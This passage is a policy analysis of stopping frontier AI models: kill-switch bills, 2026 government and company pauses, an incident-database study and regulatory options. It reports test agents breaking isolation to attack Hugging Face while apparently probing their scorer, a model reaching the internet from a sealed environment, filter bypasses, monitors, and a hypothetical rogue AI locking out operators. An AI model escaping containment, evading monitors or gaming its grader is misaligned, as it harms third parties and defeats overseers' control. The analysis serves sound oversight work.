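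For open-weight models, a decision made before release matters much more than a later stop order. A developer could first test the model on its own servers and publish the weights only once it was confident it would not need to recall them. A law could require such a test period. The requirement would burden researchers and small companies that value open models because nobody can withdraw them.

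### Objections to government stop orders

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a mandate can create a false baseline of safety. He argues that companies may do only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer. Citigroup, for example, had the order limits that the rules required but set one so high that it was nearly useless.

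Seat-belt reminders are evidence on the other side, since most carmakers went well beyond the legal minimum once IIHS published ratings that let customers compare their cars. Without a legal baseline, there may also be no baseline at all. According to Perez, none of the safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provides for halting a model that is already running. Thierer's warning therefore supports testing shutdowns and publishing the results more than it supports having no requirement.

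Thierer also fears that American companies would fall behind foreign rivals that the law does not cover. He compares the bill to American drone rules, which he blames for holding back an industry that China now dominates. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, replies that cars can go fast because they have brakes. Neither analogy shows how much the bill would cost. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can already cut off access, so maintaining a shutdown capability should cost far less than the years of approvals in the drone example. The power to issue stop orders could cost more, because foreign customers might prefer a supplier whose models Washington can't shut down.

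A government could also abuse the power to order a shutdown. For example, an official could use a real but minor incident as a pretext to punish a company that had criticised the government. Thierer raises constitutional free speech concerns, since people use these models to find and publish information. Reason recalls a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because of similar fears.

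Leaving a shutdown power out of the law would not remove this danger. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it. He points out that the government has already used export controls to force a shutdown. A statute with a defined trigger and court review could restrain officials, but only if they had to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act would still let them use export controls instead. The FRONTIER Act is better in this respect because its procedure is exclusive, but no court could halt a provisional order before the final order was issued. Until then, a company could seek only a hearing before an officer the Secretary had chosen.

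Some critics worry that any means of shutting down a widely used model would be an attractive target for hackers, as the safety controllers at the Saudi petrochemical plant were. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch that depended on those servers would then be useless.

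Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would send a shutdown order to the company, whose staff would carry it out, so an attacker could not halt every developer's models by breaking into a single government system. An attacker could still forge an order or break into one company. Developers could reduce these risks by verifying each order through a separate channel and requiring two people to approve a full shutdown. They would also need a way to cut off the servers without relying on the model or its passwords. The bill leaves all of these details to later rules.

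An order could also arrive too late. Thierer thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The bill partly supports his view, because a company would have up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and the Secretary would then have to consult two other officials. In a fast-moving attack, the bill would help mainly by requiring companies to have a shutdown capability, which they could use without waiting for an order. When a system is still out of control, the reporting deadline should be hours.

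Shutting down a model can also harm people who depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about business continuity. If hundreds of hospitals used one model to sort urgent messages from patients, a shutdown would affect all of them at once. As with robotaxis, the harm grows with the number of systems that stop together.

The bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. Moving customers to an earlier version could avoid much of the disruption, but that version may share the fault that prompted the order. Perez suggests requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without the AI system. Hospitals, for example, would need enough staff to identify the most urgent patients. This would reduce the harm from a shutdown, whether it followed an order or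 an ordinary technical failure.

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The two bills differ on who would trigger a stop. Under one of them, CISA, which specialises in protecting computer networks and infrastructure, would act for the Secretary of Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act would instead create an office for AI security in the Commerce Department, and that office would have to find its own experts.

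Whichever department decides, it will depend heavily on evidence from the developer, which loses money when its model stops. California's driverless-car regulator similarly relied on Cruise's account of a collision. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government demand documents and testimony, but gathering them takes time. Reports from companies that use the models would help, because a bank or hospital may notice a fault before the developer does. These companies could also help judge when a model is safe to restart, since the Act sets no procedure for that decision.

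## How frontier models were halted in 2026: company pauses and one government directive

No American statute gave officials a defined power to halt a frontier model in 2026. The federal government still halted some by using export controls, and companies halted some under promises they had written themselves.

### What developers had promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to set thresholds in advance for intolerable risks from their models. Each company would choose its own thresholds, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

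Companies put such promises into published safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that many include a commitment to halt development if "capabilities of concern" emerge before the company has suitable protections.

Under the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, if a model neared a dangerous capability before the protections were ready, the company could put development or deployment on hold or take other precautions, such as more precise testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that one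 developer should not pause for safety measures while others carry on.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of serious risk. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

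OpenAI can therefore continue with a model that reaches Critical if it believes its safeguards are good enough, and its standard of "sufficiently minimized" has no numerical threshold. An inspector could at least compare Citigroup's $2 billion order limit with the bank's normal trades. Nobody outside these companies had a formal role in deciding whether a model had met the halting condition.

### The June directive

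The government directive came first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and limited Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cybersecurity teams and infrastructure companies. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

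Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

The government cited national security and the bypass of Fable's filters, but it never published the directive or stated its legal basis. A week earlier the president had signed an executive order that recognised the dangers of frontier models but, as Perez notes, did not authorise mandatory government approval of new ones.

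Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the filters, and none had found a method that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier model releases.

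These objections are serious but incomplete, because a demonstration shows only the least that a bypass can do. If Fable was better at hacking than GPT-5.5, the same method might have produced more dangerous results for a more skilled user. In the earlier comparison, the government needed evidence that H, the harm averted, was large. Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, said that H was close to zero, and the government published nothing that would let anyone check.

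The loss from the stop is easier to see. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access, though they could switch to a weaker Anthropic model or to a competitor.

The order also restricted the wrong group. A filter bypass works equally well for American and foreign criminals, and most foreign users, such as a Canadian accountant or a Korean student, pose no danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it would have kept serving any American who knew the bypass. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so officials who use them to deal with a faulty filter cut off users by citizenship rather than by risk.

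Future orders might be narrower. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would let a company comply without cutting off everybody, but users might have to prove their citizenship even for everyday requests.

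The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June. Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, with a classifier that blocked the bypass. Perez praises this conditional reopening because laws on halting AI barely address how a system should restart. The condition was modest, though, since Anthropic expected people to find other bypasses.

Anthropic agreed in principle that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that it said should be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would create part of such a process.

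OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It complied under protest, according to Perez, who traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements that began in 2024. The model came out on 9 July. The delay was legally voluntary, but a company may find it hard to refuse a request when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its best products.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

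In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated. According to Perez's summary of their report, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the program that scored their test.

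Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, detected it, contained it, and reported it to law enforcement. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it. OpenAI identified itself as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it occurred.

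OpenAI could presumably have halted its own test at any time that week, but nobody there knew there was a reason to. The company's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), acknowledges that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had emerged in the company's research systems more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

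This stop was missed because detection was poor, and competitive pressure may have played no part. An outside regulator that depended on OpenAI's monitoring would have missed it too. Hugging Face noticed because the agents were in its systems, but it could stop only what they did there. A target with a weaker security team might not have noticed. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

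OpenAI permanently deactivated one of the models involved, an unreleased one that it has not named. The agents were not running with the safeguards that OpenAI's public products had at the time. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Developers often reduce a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so testing is one of the times when a working stop matters most.

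### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI had reason to halt one of its own models before the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model had failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI then used those failures to build new tests. The pause was small and had a clear purpose, but the public learned of it only afterwards.

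The response to the breach was much larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several measures with different scopes:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters when they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code and then reviewed each type of work separately.
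- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and wrote on 6 September that the pause "did not halt all research". Being able to stop only some of the work is an advantage of a company's own pause, because staff who know the systems can halt what is risky and let a harmless experiment finish. But an outsider who reads that OpenAI has paused training can't tell how much of it has stopped.

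OpenAI separately restricted Astra, its next flagship model, which had no part in the July breach. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue.

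OpenAI's pause is the best evidence that a voluntary framework can work as intended. A test result triggered it, not an accident, and OpenAI acted on a possibility without waiting for proof. The stop was narrow, and the condition for restarting each piece of work was reasonably clear.

The decision to release Astra is harder to assess from outside. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI began a phased release, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

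OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of attempts to defeat its cybersecurity limits, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July breach. In tests modelled on the breach, researchers gave each model very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what score was good enough. The tests modelled on the breach are also most useful for checking whether that kind of incident will happen again.

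For users, OpenAI built both hard and soft stops into Astra. A monitor pauses the task if it detects that the model may be exceeding its instructions. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends. This difference is sensible because there may be nobody watching such software to answer a warning. OpenAI admits that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

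### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access from an environment that should have had none, and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under new security requirements. The company had judged its research environment safe enough to restart, but the environment still had a security gap, so that judgement was at least partly wrong. OpenAI says that it contained the incident, and the access was limited, so the new safeguards may have helped.

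This time OpenAI searched more thoroughly for weaknesses before restarting. It assigned teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, in Business Standard, reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. The company fixed these and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has better safeguards. A firm rule like this is easier to check than a judgement that the risk is low enough.

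OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. No rule required the company to announce either the pause or the restart, although the end of a pause matters as much to the public as its beginning. The delay may have been harmless, and OpenAI may have wanted to finish its report first.

| Stop | What halted | What continued | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users | Anthropic's other models | In stages, by 1 July |
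| OpenAI's training pause, after the July breach | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Some research under stricter controls | After two weeks, or on 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI's restriction of Astra, 7 August | Work below the new security standard | Work that met the standard | As each type of work met the standard |
| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security testing by AI agents | 1 October |

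OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) gives this as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic also voluntarily halted some evaluations, paused some training environments, and delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic said it had decided on the delay independently of any security incidents. If so, this is a rare case of a company slowing down without an incident prompting it.

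### How quickly a company can stop its own models

OpenAI's rules from August set deadlines for reacting to a dangerous agent. Once its monitoring system detects worrying activity, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within the next 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

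The important part of OpenAI's rule is that uncertainty leads to a halt by default, whereas at the Shanghai hospital a prescription went ahead if the pharmacist did not respond in time. Halting by default suits the risk, since an unnecessary pause in an experiment usually wastes some computing time, while an escaped agent may be breaking into another company. But people still have to carry out the pause, and being "expected to" do so is weaker than an automatic cut-off.

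By November, OpenAI had built Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping its AI workloads. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, within 35 seconds of an order, Control Room can stop a research workload from producing further output. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build a shutdown into their own experiments.

A faster switch shortens only the last step. If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, an agent can run for an hour before anyone gives the order, and the switch's 35 seconds add about 1% to that time. In July, OpenAI took a week to recognise the problem. Faster detection and an automatic halt for the clearest violations would reduce the danger far more than a faster switch.

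Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company under financial pressure could save a lot of money by monitoring less, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

### When the company judges its own trigger

OpenAI made all the decisions to call Astra Critical, accept its safeguards and restart training. The company has expertise that no government agency can easily match and can inspect its own systems, but it also loses money whenever it stops training.

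An invented example shows how this can distort a decision even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose that continuing a training run has a probability p of causing $10 billion of harm, and that the developer would bear a tenth of this through lawsuits and lost trust. A pause would cost it $100 million in delays and another $200 million because customers would move to competitors. Pausing then pays for the developer only if

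p × $1 billion > $300 million

which means a probability above 30%. For society as a whole, customers who move from one company to another are mostly not a loss. A pause is worthwhile if

p × $10 billion > $100 million

or a probability above 1%. Between 1% and 30%, the developer has a financial reason to continue when it should stop.

If all developers paused together, the $200 million loss would disappear, and the threshold for each would fall from 30% to 10%. Coordination would therefore solve a large part of the problem. The rest would remain even if a developer had no competitors, because the developer bears only a tenth of the harm. Making developers liable for more of the harm or giving the decision to someone else would reduce the remainder.

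OpenAI behaved better than this simple calculation predicts. It paused Astra work when it merely could not rule out a dangerous capability, and it accepted delays that no law required. But it made these choices a few weeks after a widely reported break-in, when another accident would have harmed it far more than usual. It is unknown whether OpenAI would be as cautious after a year without such an incident.

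The judgement also depends on particular people. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, including its head of safety systems. They may have left for reasons unrelated to safety, but the effectiveness of a framework that relies on internal advice depends on the quality of the advisers and their standing with the leadership.

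Courts may eventually judge some of these decisions. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company put growth ahead of safety. A lawsuit comes too late to stop a system, but it could make OpenAI and its competitors more cautious by raising the share of the harm they expect to pay for.

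Officials have a different bias, toward stopping models. A minister who fails to stop a dangerous model may lose their job, while the losses from stopping a harmless one fall on its users and developer. The June directive fits this pattern, but it isn't proof of bias because the evidence behind it remains secret. This bias is why published grounds and a right of appeal matter, just as an outside check matters for a company that judges itself.

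### Competition and the promise to slow down

Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause pledge has some merit, because a careful developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful ones. But any developer can use this argument, and if all of them do, none of them will stop. The argument is also much weaker against a short pause for repairs than against an indefinite one. OpenAI's two training pauses, for example, lasted about 25 days in total, and it still released Astra in September.

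OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing in its case for common rules. InfoCom reports that the company described its September pause as a costly choice, made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. This is more useful than a fixed period, which could be too long for a small fault and too short for a serious one, but somebody has to decide how much time is enough.

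In July, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that developers coordinate checkpoints as capabilities rise. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day. Perez points out that these measures would govern how fast developers build new models, not who may halt one that is already running.

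The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Under it, OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls, and in November it signed contracts with four outside organisations. Critics compared the assessors' access with an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

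In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the arrangement plausibly satisfies the Accord but falls short of Altman's promise. If he is right, the Accord may have lowered expectations by giving the company an easier commitment to meet. He also welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to appoint them. The assessors examine the company's systems and publish what they find, but their main limitation for halting a model is that the tasks OpenAI has described do not include ordering the company to stop.

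OpenAI has moved towards firmer conditions in its own proposals. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then need a documented reason to continue training, whereas the usual default is to train until somebody finds a reason to stop. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its frontier AI law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

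Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each set level. OpenAI favours measuring the level with perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text) and other tests.

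A numerical trigger would leave less room for judgement than "sufficiently minimized" does. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve such reasoning, so a model could become much better at hacking while its score stayed the same. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

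## Regulatory options between a mandate and a voluntary scheme

Before choosing a rule, a regulator needs to know why harmful AI systems keep running. The people involved may lack the authority to halt them, the technical means may not exist, or people may not use a stop that works. Each problem needs a different remedy. Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents is the best evidence so far on how common each problem is.

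### Why nobody stopped the system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his questions. For each of the other 1,400, two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled disagreements under rules he had written beforehand and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm. Removing the 187 incidents in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

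In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete. In the other 241, institutions usually intervened. Companies withdrew 76 systems, government agencies halted 58, courts halted 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. A technical cutoff inside the system worked in only 32 cases.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, usually the authority to require it. Perez's example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts used it for years despite evidence of inaccuracy and racial bias, because no institution had the job of suspending it. The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agents.

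| | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| **All harms** | **506** | **126** |
| Agents only (any harm) | 5 | 30 |

The evidence about software agents is thin, since they account for only six of the 30 agents with missing technology. Among the physical harms, 18 of the 51 technical gaps involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Developers can already switch off a chatbot. They presumably lack a reliable way to detect the danger in time, which a duty to build an off switch would not provide.

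The coding also has limits. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system but in only 60% on what could have. The study's chance-corrected score for the second question implies that they would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and he changed the coding of five. He did not measure how consistently the models separated missing authority from missing technology.

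That distinction also depends heavily on counting deepfakes and similar content as missing authority. If all 236 informational cases in the table's first column moved to the second, authority would be missing in 43% of the 632 cases instead of 80%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the overall result is less secure than the large numbers make it seem. The database also leaves out most stops that worked unnoticed, so the 80% figure does not measure how often stops fail.

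### Rules about methods, results and planning

A prescriptive safety rule specifies the method, such as a seat-belt interlock, while a performance-based rule specifies the result and lets firms choose the method. In a 2003 article, the regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer added to these management-based rules, which require a firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

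One argument is that prescriptive rules suit similar firms that face a problem with a known solution, and that performance-based rules work when the regulator can measure the result. When firms differ widely and results are hard to measure, management-based rules, which require each firm to plan how it will manage its own risks, may be the only practical choice. The regulator must then judge whether each plan is good enough.

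Whether a regulator can measure the result depends on how often the dangerous event could occur. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of no failure in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For this chance to fall to 5%, n must be about 3/p. It therefore takes about three million error-free payments to show with 95% confidence that an agent makes fewer than one wrong payment in a million. A company whose agents make 200,000 payments a day could collect that evidence in 15 days. No one can collect such evidence about AI catastrophes, which is one reason the laws for frontier developers mostly regulate planning.

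### Seven options

A payment agent is a useful example because the money at risk is easy to calculate. Suppose a furniture importer uses an AI agent to pay 20 supplier invoices, averaging $1,000 each, on each of 250 working days a year. The importer wants a limit of $5,000 per payment and $40,000 per day. The agent's provider has 10,000 similar customers.

A regulator could leave this limit to the provider or take over some of the decisions. The table lists seven options from least to most compulsory.

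| Option | Real example | What the firm still decides | How it is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published voluntary commitments | The Seoul commitments of 2024 | Its promises and whether to keep them | Outsiders compare promises with conduct |
| Duty to publish a safety framework | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | What the framework promises | Officials review documents and incident reports |
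| Independent audit | Illinois's SB 315 | What the framework promises and which auditor to hire | An auditor inspects the firm every year |
| Duty to maintain and test a shutdown capability | The EU's kill function for algorithmic trading | When to use it | The firm tests its systems and regulators can examine them |
| Graded measures on by default, with logged overrides | Prescription warnings at the Shanghai hospital | When an exception is justified | Pharmacists review the reasons doctors enter |
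| Automatic stops on defined triggers | China's suspension of chatbot users after repeated unlawful inputs | How to detect the trigger | Officials assess the service when it registers |
| Public stop orders | The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX | How to design a repair | The agency approves the return to service |

A regulator can combine these options. For example, an auditor could test a shutdown capability, and a stop order could rely on it.

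### Promises and published frameworks

A voluntary commitment costs the government little and can start at once. The importer's provider would promise to enforce whatever limit each customer chose, but it could drop the promise if false stops drove customers away, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training.

The European Union gives some voluntary promises legal weight. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they judge its systemic risks unacceptable. Perez points out that the company makes this judgement itself, but the European Commission must take such commitments into account when it sets a fine.

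After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a shutdown capability, he convened a working group to design a different policy (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The law that followed covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

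The developer must explain in its framework how it sets danger thresholds, chooses protections, uses outside testers, secures its models and manages the risks of using them internally. The law's ten required topics do not expressly include the ability to shut a model down, but a developer could cover this under its response to serious incidents.

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue even for the smallest company in this group. The penalty makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to write vague promises, because "we will respond appropriately" is harder to break than "we will halt the model within ten minutes." A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

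New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now closely resembles California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. The department might use this power to require more precise promises from developers. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

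Both states also require reports of serious incidents, and the deadline is 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But Perez notes that neither law specifies what officials should do with the reports.

A similar law for payment agents would require the importer's provider to publish its policy on spending limits. If that policy wrongly stopped a payment, the importer would bear any resulting cost, such as a late fee. The provider could avoid most of the law's effect by promising only "limits suited to each customer".

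### Independent audits

The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Illinois tries to address this problem in its own law, SB 315, which was enacted in July 2026 and is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

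The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The audit also mainly tests whether the developer followed its own framework. If the importer's provider promised a $50,000 limit and always applied it, an auditor would probably find it compliant, even though a $45,000 mistake could ruin a small customer.

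If a payment audit also counted false stops and approved exceptions, it would show whether the limit was too strict or whether staff were ignoring it. The audit would add no false stops because it would not stop any payments. A provider might tighten its controls just before an annual inspection, but the auditor could prevent this by sampling payments from random dates throughout the year.

### A shutdown that the firm controls

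A duty to maintain a shutdown capability would address the missing technology in Perez's study. The European rule for trading firms requires this capability and, like Citigroup's order limits, leaves much of its use to the firm's judgement. Under such a duty, the importer's provider would have to be able to cancel every unsent payment and revoke the agents' access to the bank.

A regulator could set a performance standard for shutdown, such as a maximum time between the command and the last payment. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard, which Perez describes, already requires developers to document how long it takes to switch off a feature everywhere it runs. It does not require them to build a shutdown capability, but a legal duty could require them to build one and measure how long it takes to work.

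Tests can cause false stops. A test that halted all the provider's agents for one hour of an eight-hour day would delay about 25,000 payments. A test on 1% of customers would delay about 250, and the provider could run the full test at night, when few invoices are due.

The easiest way to evade the rule would be to test only whether the AI model stops responding, not whether money stops leaving accounts. Without a better trigger, this kind of duty would have achieved little in the 340 incidents where a stop was available but unused.

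### Limits on by default, and automatic stops

Under a law that requires graded measures by default, an AI agent would pay ordinary invoices and ask a manager to approve any above $5,000. The system would record who approved the payment and why. Under a law that requires an automatic stop, the agent could not pay the invoice, so an accountant would have to phone the supplier, confirm the bill and pay it by hand.

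If 2% of the importer's 5,000 invoices a year are genuine bills above $5,000, each rule will interrupt 100 legitimate payments. If a manager's approval costs $5 in staff time, and a phone call and the resulting delay cost $60, the default limit will cost $500 a year and the automatic stop will cost $6,000.

Fake invoices for $30,000 also arrive occasionally. The accountant's phone call exposes all of them, but the manager approves half without noticing. The automatic stop therefore saves an extra $15,000 per fake, on average, and costs an extra $5,500 a year. It is the better choice if

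number of fakes a year × $15,000 > $5,500

or if a fake arrives more often than about once every three years. A careful manager who caught 90% of them would save nearly as much as the phone call, and the automatic stop would then be worthwhile only if nearly two fakes arrived each year. Training managers or showing them a clearer warning might therefore be cheaper than removing their power to decide.

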